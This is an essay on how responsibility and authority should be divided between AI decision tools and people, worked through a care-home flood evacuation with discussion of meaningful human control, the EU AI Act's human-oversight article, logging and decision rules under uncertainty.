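Even when properly weighed, the relevant reasons may show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Kozlovski calls this underdetermination. His example, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Arthur's choice between a last month in his own room and three more months in hospital may be another. The lack of a common unit doesn't always cause this problem. For example, we can see that rejecting immigrants because of their names is less just than using fair quotas, even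 without a unit of justice.

The tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to human reasons, is hard to apply when those reasons don't settle a choice, because it is unclear what the system should do. One proposal is that the system should respond only to good reasons, rather than to whatever motivates the user, but someone choosing between careers in law and as a clarinetist can have good reasons for both. Another is to limit the system to a moral operational design domain, a stated set of situations in which it is able and morally permitted to operate, but reasons can still conflict in those situations.

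Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her self-driving car manually. The car lets her until she fails to slow down for an obstruction, then takes back control, because her immediate wish now conflicts with the more distant reason of safety. Under a similar rule, the care home might honour residents' wishes until they conflicted with survival. The home would always have an answer, but it would send Arthur to hospital every time.

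Kozlovski objects that assigning values to reasons in this way may require a unit of measurement that doesn't exist. He imagines an officer dealing with soldiers who have mutinied, perhaps over unpaid wages. Software could put numbers on justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate the ideal response. Kozlovski finds this absurd because several responses are defensible and no calculation can show which is best.

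Tracing responsibility becomes harder because explanations become less useful. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that chooses a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. But the pear's sweetness is a reason to choose the pear, and the planner can't explain why creaminess should matter more. A doctor would have the same difficulty with a tool that recommended giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B and cited only A's age. An explanation might help her rule out clearly bad reasons, such as A's race, but she still couldn't tell B's family why A came first.

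However, a doctor who chose A without a tool couldn't show that A was the better choice either, though she could stand behind her decision. The philosopher Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, argues that when reasons leave a choice open, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. On this view, the manager's promise to Arthur's family adds a reason that a random pick would not.

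The bigger danger is a tool that breaks the tie without any indication that it has done so. The doctor then receives an arbitrary choice that looks like a finding and may not realise she was free to choose B. Some theorists want tools to make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski points out that this could severely limit their use if the cases are common. He uses philosophical examples to argue that they are common, but acknowledges that researchers still need to establish this, ideally with real cases.

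### The argument from competence

People often fail to separate two arguments for leaving the evacuation decision to the manager. SAPEA, for example, objects in consecutive sentences that AI can't adequately represent many values and that its mandate is questionable. Improving the tool might resolve the objection about values, but it wouldn't give the tool a mandate.

The argument from competence is that AI judges worse than people do. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that decision-makers build up practical wisdom through repeated experience, and that analysts can't fully formalise this wisdom or capture it with statistics. Prochaska and Alfandre warn that when a tool recommends a single answer, doctors may not be able to see the range of possible answers or how probable each one is. They conclude that doctors have to combine the tool's output with their own expertise. The finding that some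 models reversed their moral advice when researchers reworded a question also supports this argument.

But better AI could overturn the argument from competence. In Huang's tests, wording already had only small effects on one of the newest models at its maximum setting. Also, a fair test would compare AI tools with real managers, who get tired and may see only one flood in a career. Suppose that over 1,000 nights with a flood warning, managers' decisions would lead to 900 deaths and a tool's decisions to 700. Someone who relies only on the argument from competence should then let the tool decide, because 200 more people would die if managers kept the decision.

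A defender could reply that this comparison counts only deaths, and counts them all equally. This is a good reply where values are in dispute, but it drops the claim that the tool judges badly and leaves only the claim that somebody has to decide whose weights to use.

### The argument from authority

The argument from authority is that only some people have a mandate to decide and can be held accountable for the result. The manager's mandate comes from her employer, the home's licence and the law. Bellenguez and colleagues describe responsibility as the counterpart of human agency, which algorithms don't have.

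This argument would still hold if the AI were more accurate. A retired general visiting his mother might be much better at evacuations than the manager, but he would have no authority to order the other residents onto a bus.

SAPEA goes too far when it questions whether AI has a mandate even to support such high-impact decisions, since a river gauge also supports the manager's decision and needs no mandate. The question is more reasonable for a tool that ranks residents for rescue or removes options from the screen, because that tool makes part of the decision.

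A more serious problem with the argument from authority is that people can delegate their authority, as with the American formula for allocating kidneys. A county council with the power to order evacuations could vote to let a tool issue the orders, and the councillors would answer for the results. The argument would then show that a person must answer for the decision, but not that a person must make it during the emergency. Requiring a human signature could make things worse, because the manager could take all the blame for a decision that the tool had effectively made.

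This objection shows that a person doesn't have to approve every order. But someone with a mandate still has to delegate the authority and be able to revoke it, and nobody can delegate authority they don't have. If the county has no right to override Ruth's refusal, it can't give that right to a tool.

Authorities can also keep value judgments for themselves without making every decision. SAPEA recommends that they set priorities, loss functions and thresholds for action before a crisis, and keep them the same whichever tool supplies the numbers. It cites the trial of Italian experts after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake as evidence that failing to separate uncertain forecasts from the rules for acting on them carries legal risk.

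If the county had published a 20% threshold, it would be responsible for that threshold, the developer would be responsible for the 12% estimate, and the manager would be responsible for applying the threshold and noticing exceptions. When several weights are defensible, the county would also choose among them publicly instead of leaving a developer to do so privately. The manager would still need permission to depart from the threshold, because a fixed rule won't anticipate every case.

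### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. The article covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

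- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and intervene, and the oversight measures can vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. SAPEA claims that the article "explicitly prohibits" high-risk systems with the human out of the loop, meaning systems that run without routine human oversight, but the article contains no such explicit prohibition.

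Only the paragraph on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, goes further, barring users from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. That paragraph would be largely unnecessary if Article 14 already required a person to approve every output. SAPEA is right that a high-risk system that nobody could monitor or stop would break the rules, but one that acts by itself may comply if a supervisor can intervene.

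It is also hard to say when oversight is "effective". According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is still no clear standard for judging whether overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limitations well enough. An inspector can easily check that a system has a stop button, but it is harder to check whether a tired manager would press it.

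The care home's flood forecast would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool that decided which residents the ambulances collected first probably would. The relevant high-risk category, in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes a system that clearly recommends how to allocate staff to fight a wildfire, even though it only supports human decisions, but excludes systems that identify flood-prone regions and suggest ways to reduce the danger. It is less clear how the category would apply to a tool that recommended evacuating on hired buses.

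The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include an ambulance-priority tool, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

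The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. It also weakens a duty that bears on tracing. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now only have to take measures to support its development.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. SAPEA considers this right highly relevant to decisions about who receives aid in a crisis. If software used Ruth's medical records to put her on the last bus and nobody reviewed the list, she might be able to invoke it. She probably couldn't use it to challenge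 the order to stay, because the manager made that decision.

California's September 2026 law on firing decisions made by AI alone raises a similar question for employers about how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. A supervisor who approves 50 dismissals in ten minutes adds very little judgment, but the employer can still blame the supervisor for those decisions.

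### What a record can establish

Tools can reduce uncertainty about what happened by keeping logs. The flood tool could log its forecast, the age of its training records, the weight it gave to each kind of death, the options it displayed and when the manager approved one. SAPEA lists logging and record-keeping among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A log might protect the manager by showing that the tool gave her only one option and no warning about its training records.

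Two investigators can agree on everything in a log and still disagree about who was responsible. Suppose the log shows that the manager approved "Stay" after 40 seconds without opening the page of details, which gave the age of the records. One investigator thinks she was careless not to open it. The other thinks the developer was careless to put such an important fact where a busy person wouldn't see it. They can't settle this from the log alone, because it doesn't record what her job required her to check, what training her employer owed her or what warnings the developer owed its users.

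Logged explanations need particular caution. Kozlovski cites research by Barez and colleagues, who found that a language model's written reasoning can look convincing without reflecting how it reached its answer. Even a faithful explanation may not show who was responsible. Santoni de Sio, one of the framework's creators, considers explainable algorithms useful for closing responsibility gaps, but neither necessary nor sufficient.

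The choice of what to log can also influence who gets the blame. If the log starts when the manager opens the screen, her name may be the only one in it. A fairer record would include who chose the training data, who bought the tool and who turned down an update. The county, the company and the developer would still have to agree in advance on what each is responsible for, and the manager would need to know the terms before her shift began.

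## How can a particular decision be divided between tool and person?

The county, the company and the developer have to decide which parts of the evacuation decision to give to the tool before they can agree on who answers for what. They could divide it by who does each task better, how closely a person supervises the tool, how confident the tool is, or what nobody yet knows about tonight's case. Each method would give the manager quite a different job.

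### Who does it better?

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. SAPEA uses a version that adds a list for AI. According to SAPEA, AI is better at quickly processing satellite images, sensor readings and weather records, while people are better at judging whether a source is credible and at supplying local knowledge that no sensor picks up. At the care home, the tool would analyse the river data and the manager would decide whether to believe the retired lock-keeper.

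Such lists go out of date as AI improves. They also compare average performance. Suppose the tool forecasts better than the manager on 95 nights out of 100, but she does better on the five nights when a sluice gate upstream has jammed, because the lock-keeper phones her. Following a list would mean using the tool's forecast on all 100 nights. And being better at a task doesn't give anyone the authority to do it, as the retired general's case showed.

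*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 criteria drawn from earlier research, such as how much a task varies, how serious a mistake would be and whether workers need to keep their skills. The task is given points on each criterion, and the weighted total indicates whether it suits automation (the AI does the task), augmentation (the AI advises and a person decides) or collaboration (the two go back and forth until they reach a decision).

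They tried the criteria on nine scientific tasks. Photographing biological specimens scored 16, which made it the only good candidate for automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30 and suited augmentation, while three scored 35 and suited collaboration. Scoring took a lot of judgment, since pairs of researchers gave opposite answers about 20% of the time and had to discuss them. Adding up points also has a drawback for life-and-death decisions, because enough reassuring answers elsewhere can outweigh serious consequences, even though those carry extra weight. The care home might want some answers to rule out automation altogether.

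### How closely does a person supervise?

Another method starts with how much a person is involved. With a human in the loop, the tool recommends an action and nothing happens until a person approves. For example, the buses might leave only when the manager signs. With a human on the loop, the tool acts within set limits while a person watches and can override it, so the buses might leave unless the manager cancels them. With a human out of the loop, the tool runs without routine oversight, though someone can usually switch it off. A floodgate, for instance, might close without anyone watching.

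Different parts of a decision can be automated to different degrees. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that assigns separate levels of automation to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also cites Shneiderman's argument that a lot of automation can coexist with a lot of human control. For example, the tool could collect every river reading and draft the seating plan for each bus, while only the manager could order the buses to leave.

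With only these labels, she still doesn't know what to look for. Li and Zhao (2026) object in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that keeping a human in the loop doesn't specify what that person should do. SAPEA adds that a person who approves recommendations has real authority only if she can understand and question them.

There is also little evidence on which setting to choose. Researchers have worked on human control of weapons, automated vehicles and health technology, but SAPEA found no evidence yet on adequate levels of control for different uses of AI in crisis management. So for now, whether the manager should approve each bus or just watch for mistakes is a matter of judgment.

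### How confident is the tool?

A tool can also handle the cases where its confidence is high and refer the rest to a person. This saves time and seems to put the person where she is most needed. The rule depends on the tool's confidence being calibrated, but even perfect calibration isn't enough to make it a good rule.

Suppose the only options are to stay or to evacuate everyone, and the tool refers a case to the manager when the flood probability $p$ is between 40% and 60%. Suppose also that reasonable people give a death caused by moving residents a relative weight $k$ between 1 and 2. Evacuating is right when $k$ is below $5p$.

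| Flood probability | Under the confidence rule | Evacuate if $k$ is below | Do reasonable people disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | The tool decides | 0.5 | No, they all stay |
| **30%** | The tool decides | 1.5 | Yes |
| **50%** | The manager decides | 2.5 | No, they all evacuate |

The rule sends her the 50% case, on which everyone would agree, and lets the tool decide the 30% case, where the right choice depends on whose values count. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 30% does not determine $k$.

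A better rule would refer cases to a person when reasonable weights fall on both sides of the tipping point, which here happens at flood probabilities between 20% and 40%. To write that rule, someone must decide before the tool is switched on which weights are reasonable.

### What is still unresolved?

Li and Zhao propose dividing decisions by the missing piece of information. Their method is called O-I-B-A-R, after its stages (OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION, RESULT). They argue that organisations give AI the written procedure, while experienced staff also know where the procedure fails. At the care home it might work like this:

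1. OPEN: state a judgment that could turn out wrong, and where it applies. "At this home, everyone should leave when the flood probability is above 20%."
2. IS: say when it holds. "It holds when we have enough buses."
3. BUT: recall a case where it failed. Suppose a neighbouring home had enough buses and left at 35%, but the hospital was full and turned the residents away.
4. Compare the success with the failure to find what changed. Here it is whether somewhere has agreed to take the residents. Turn that into a question to answer before acting, which Li and Zhao call a suspension.
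5. ACTION: act on the answer.
6. RESULT: use the outcome to confirm the rule, adjust its threshold or add a variable that it lacked.

The real incident is useful as a BUT because it shows something that isn't in the rule, whereas "It fails when we don't have enough buses" only reverses the IS.

Who handles an open question depends on what is needed to answer it. If the answer is in a hospital's bed register, the tool looks it up. If someone has to interpret the situation on the spot, the question goes to a person. The instruction "refer complex cases to the nurse" then becomes "call the nurse if it is unclear whether a resident understands the danger", which is much easier for staff to follow at night.

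Li and Zhao have not tested whether this improves decisions, and they propose experiments that could show it doesn't. They also warn against assuming that the list of variables is complete. If $T$ cases in a row reveal nothing new, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one will is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/T}$$

After 30 evacuations, that is still 9.5%. The formula assumes that cases are independent, conditions stay the same and staff report their failures. If a nurse can lose her job over a log entry, she may leave it out, and the rules will look more complete than they are.

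Another gap in the method is that it hands a decision to a person only when a value that matters cannot be resolved reliably. If a tool could predict the manager's $k$ correctly 98% of the time, it would rarely need to ask her under this rule, even though predicting $k$ doesn't give the tool her authority to set it. The care home therefore has to ask who is entitled to settle each question as well as who can find the answer.

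### What should the tool not do at all?

A moral operational design domain sets the outer limits. SAPEA takes the idea from *Meaningful human control* (2021), which argues that a human-AI system needs an explicit domain of this kind and that the AI has to stay within it. The domain is the overlap between what the system can do and what it may do. For the flood tool, it might look like this:

| | Morally permitted | Not permitted |
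|---|---|---|
| **Able** | Forecast floods on this river and draft a bus plan | Send the buses without the manager's order |
| **Not able** | Forecast a flood from a dam failure it has no data on | Overrule Ruth's refusal after reading only her care record |

Only the top-left cell is inside the domain. Better technology could move tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right column to the left. Somebody still has to decide which tasks belong in each column, and the paper doesn't claim to do that. It treats such a domain as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control, and says the methods for building one depend on the system.

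SAPEA also names four areas where it considers AI inadequate for crisis management. Its reasons differ in kind, so some of these limits are likely to last longer than others.

The arguments from competence and authority both support leaving moral trade-offs to people. A better tool might represent values adequately, but it still wouldn't have a mandate to decide between them.

A person handles local context because of the tool's present limits, which could change, since the developer could add records from this valley and test the tool here. The tool will still lack some information, such as which resident's son always turns up with a van, until somebody enters it.

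Unprecedented crises are also excluded because of the tool's limited ability, since there is no training data for them. That is a good reason to distrust the tool's forecast of an unprecedented flood, but the manager has no experience of one either, so her forecast may be no better.

On trust-building, SAPEA again argues from ability, saying that AI can't replicate emotional intelligence, cultural sensitivity and diplomatic skill. That may not stay true, and some families might already prefer a patient chatbot to a harassed manager. A better argument, from principle, is that a person or an organisation has to stand behind a promise, even if a tool writes it. When the manager promises Arthur's family that someone will stay with him, they can hold her to it.

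### The care-home decision, divided

The care home can combine these methods by taking each uncertainty in turn. It asks whether information obtainable tonight would settle the question, which source has a good record on it, and who is entitled to settle whatever is left. The following division is an illustration that nobody has tested:

| Uncertainty | What the tool supplies | Who decides | What goes on record | What triggers a review |
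|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Will it flood?** | A probability, its range and the age of the data | The manager, on whether to rely on it | The forecast, the time and the tool's version | A new reading, a missing forecast or water in the car park |
| **What would the move do to residents?** | An estimated risk for each resident | The nurse, who corrects the estimates | Each correction and the reason | A change in a resident's condition |
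| **What are the options?** | Possible plans, vehicles and destinations | The manager, who rules out unworkable plans | The plans she rejected and why | A closed road or a full hospital |
| **May staff move Ruth?** | The relevant rules and questions to ask her | The nurse on whether she understands, then the manager on what the rules allow | Ruth's own words and the nurse's assessment | Ruth changes her mind or becomes confused |
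| **How much does each kind of death count?** | The values of $k$ at which the best plan changes | The county, after consulting residents and families | The weight, who chose it and any departure from it | A flood, a complaint or the yearly review |
| **Who is in charge?** | The contact list from the emergency plan | The county, before the flood season | Names and handover times | A county order, or a manager nobody can reach |

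Suppose the county has set $k$ at 1.5. If everyone stays, the expected loss is $10p$. Moving the riverside wing costs 0.8 deaths, which count as 1.2, and a flood would kill 5 of the residents who remain, so the loss is $1.2 + 5p$. Evacuating everyone costs 2 deaths, which count as 3. The best plan is therefore:

- below 24%, keep everyone in place
- between 24% and 36%, move the riverside wing
- above 36%, evacuate everyone

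At 30%, the manager moves the wing. If a reading at 2 a.m. raises the probability to 40%, the tool alerts her that the forecast has crossed 36%, and she sends for more buses. If the only available coaches have no heating, the estimate of 2 deaths is too low, and she should record that she changed the estimate but kept the county's weight. An inquiry could then check the estimate against what happened on the coaches.

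The same steps work for the 85-year-old woman who may have giant cell arteritis. A tool could estimate the probability of the disease from similar patients and list the tests that might change that estimate. Her doctor checks whether the estimate fits her and which treatments are medically acceptable. But it is largely up to her how to weigh the side effects of steroids against the risk of blindness. If the tool puts the probability at 15% and she would want treatment at anything above 10%, that is a reason to treat her even if her doctor would not have treated below 30%. The record should contain the estimate, her reasons and the doctor's advice. A test result or any change in her sight should reopen the decision.

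The two cases differ mainly in who has the authority to choose the weight. The woman can choose it for herself, but no resident can choose $k$ for the other 99.

### When people and tools depend on each other

One objection to a table like the care home's is that nobody can divide a decision once and for all, because its parts affect each other. If the nurse corrects the residents' risks, for example, the bus plan changes. SAPEA points out that classic models of automation assume one operator in a stable setting, while a crisis involves many people and machines whose roles keep shifting.

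Giving more work to the tool can make the person worse at her own part. According to research that Irons and colleagues review, automating the gathering of information can improve people's awareness of a situation, while automating the decision reduces it. If the tool then fails, the person has to take over without knowing what is going on. A manager who has spent the night watching a screen that shows "Stay" may not know which corridor has the wheelchairs.

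People who design human-AI teams recommend planning for this dependence. SAPEA recommends designing for shared activity and common ground, so that people can see what a tool is doing and redirect it. For example, the manager should be able to see that the tool has assumed 12 wheelchair users, change the number to 19 and get a new bus plan at once. *Meaningful human control* similarly calls for people and AI to have compatible pictures of the situation. If the tool plans for 12 wheelchairs while a nurse can see 19, the nurse can't use the plan.

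Irons and colleagues suggest that such back-and-forth work is most useful when a task is new, its parts are tightly connected, uncertainty is unacceptably high or someone needs to create something new. They present this as a hypothesis, because they found much less research on when to collaborate with AI than on when to automate.

The objection succeeds against a fixed list of tasks, but responsibility still has to be clear. During the night, the tool might take over phoning hospitals so that the nurse can sit with Ruth, and the nurse might take the calls back if the lines go down. But the home has to know in advance who may order the evacuation and who chose $k$. If those responsibilities shift too, nobody may be able to say afterwards who decided.

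### What the person needs in order to decide

The table lists who decides, but the person named may not be able to, for example because she has too little time. If the tool ranks 100 residents for rescue and she takes two minutes to check each one, she needs three hours and 20 minutes. If the buses arrive in 40 minutes, she can check only 20. The tool should therefore pick out for her the residents whose place on the list depends most on a doubtful estimate, or the home should start earlier.

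She also needs to know the residents and the tool's usual mistakes well enough to question its advice, and she needs the authority to refuse it. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should have control over decisions that others hold them responsible for. A company that disciplines managers for departing from the tool's recommendation takes that control away, even if the screen has an "override" button.

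Finally, she needs practice. SAPEA warns that relying too much on language models can erode critical thinking and, over time, people's skills and awareness of the situation. It draws on general research because there has been little research on language models in crises. Irons and colleagues cite several earlier studies in advising against full automation where workers still need to be able to do a task by hand. This evidence is a reason to take skill loss seriously, but it doesn't show how quickly a care-home manager would lose her judgment or how often she would have to practise to keep it.

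Some skills can be lost without much harm. If the manager forgets how to work out bus routes by hand, the home can keep a printed map. It matters much more if she can no longer tell when a frail resident is too ill to travel, since she may need to catch the tool's mistakes about that. Floods are so rare that she would get little practice even without a tool.

Drills could help with both problems. SAPEA reports that people who train firefighters with AI simulations describe the simulations as a powerful way to sharpen judgment under stress. The care home could run two drills a year, one with the tool switched off and one in which the manager writes down her decision before seeing the tool's recommendation. Comparing her decision with the recommendation would also show whether she ever disagrees with the tool, and whether she is right when she does.

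### Handling the uncertainty that remains

Even a well-divided decision leaves some uncertainty, and what the manager can do about it depends on the kind. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) describes a classification by Hansson that includes doubt about what is possible. New facts don't necessarily reduce this kind of doubt.

Decision-makers do more than seek information when they face uncertainty. *Coping with Uncertainty* identifies five strategies, including reasoning from assumptions, weighing pros and cons, and suppressing the uncertainty. Writing an assumption down makes it safer. If a manager writes "We assume the road stays open until 3 a.m.", the night staff know what to watch, while a manager who just puts the road out of her mind may not notice when it floods.

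**Postponement.** Nordström distinguishes passive postponement, or waiting to see what happens, from active postponement, which means looking for more information in the meantime. Suppose the flood probability is 30%, all deaths count equally, and evacuating now costs 2 expected deaths. The manager could wait for the imperfect forecast described earlier, which gives an alarm before 90% of floods but also in 10% of dry cases. Let $r$ be the chance that, if a flood is coming, it cuts off the road before the buses can leave. Her expected loss from waiting is

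$$0.27(2 + 8r) + 0.03 \times 10 + 0.07 \times 2 = 0.98 + 2.16r$$

The three terms cover floods with an alarm, floods without one and false alarms. Waiting is better than leaving now if $r$ is below about 47%. Such a large risk is acceptable because the forecast is so valuable. If she would learn nothing by waiting, she should leave now.

**Reversible steps.** The person deciding can also make a provisional decision and return to it later, which Nordström calls semi-closure. Moving only the riverside wing is partly provisional. The other 60 residents can still be moved later while the road is passable, but a death on the first bus can't be undone. Nordström warns that people may not commit to a decision they expect to change. For example, staff who think everyone will be back by breakfast may not pack a week's medicines. Nordström therefore recommends setting criteria for revision in advance,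 as the 24% and 36% thresholds do.

Taking small steps is one of several ways to make a hard decision easier. *Second-Order Decisions* (2023) compares it with adopting rules and delegating, and shows that each strategy distributes the burdens of deciding differently. The county's fixed weight takes months of argument but spares the manager a hard decision at midnight. If she leaves the choice to the doctor, her job is easier, but the doctor then has to make that choice.

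**Structured argument.** Sometimes there is no usable probability, perhaps because the river gauge has failed. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, treats the standard decision rules as arguments that people can examine alongside others. Maximin picks the option with the least bad worst case, which here is evacuating, because 2 deaths are better than 10. The Hurwicz criterion gives the best case a weight of $\beta$ and the worst case a weight of $1-\beta$. Staying then scores $10(1-\beta)$ deaths and evacuating scores 2, so the manager should stay only if $\beta$ is above 0.8. In this example the arithmetic is the same as for a flood probability below 20%, but $\beta$ reflects how cautious she wants to be, not how likely a flood is.

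Both rules depend on which outcomes she counts as possible. If the flood could sweep a coach off the road and kill 12 people, the worst case for evacuating is worse than the worst case for staying, so under maximin she should now stay. Betz credits Hansson with the point that drawing the line between possible and impossible can matter as much as choosing the rule.

Betz also discusses Hansson's symmetry arguments, which can reveal this kind of oversight. If someone says "We must leave, because the river could kill ten people", the manager should ask whether leaving could lead to something equally bad. Betz considers such arguments weak and preliminary, so they are better for finding a missing possibility than for making the final choice.

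In another of Hansson's methods, hypothetical retrospection, she imagines looking back on the decision from each possible outcome. She considers whether she could defend evacuating if the night stayed dry and two residents died on the bus, and whether she could defend staying if ten drowned. She should judge herself by what she knew at the time, since otherwise any choice that turned out badly would look wrong.

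If she finds that she could defend either, she has to pick one and should record in the log that she did, so that nobody later mistakes her choice for the result of a calculation.
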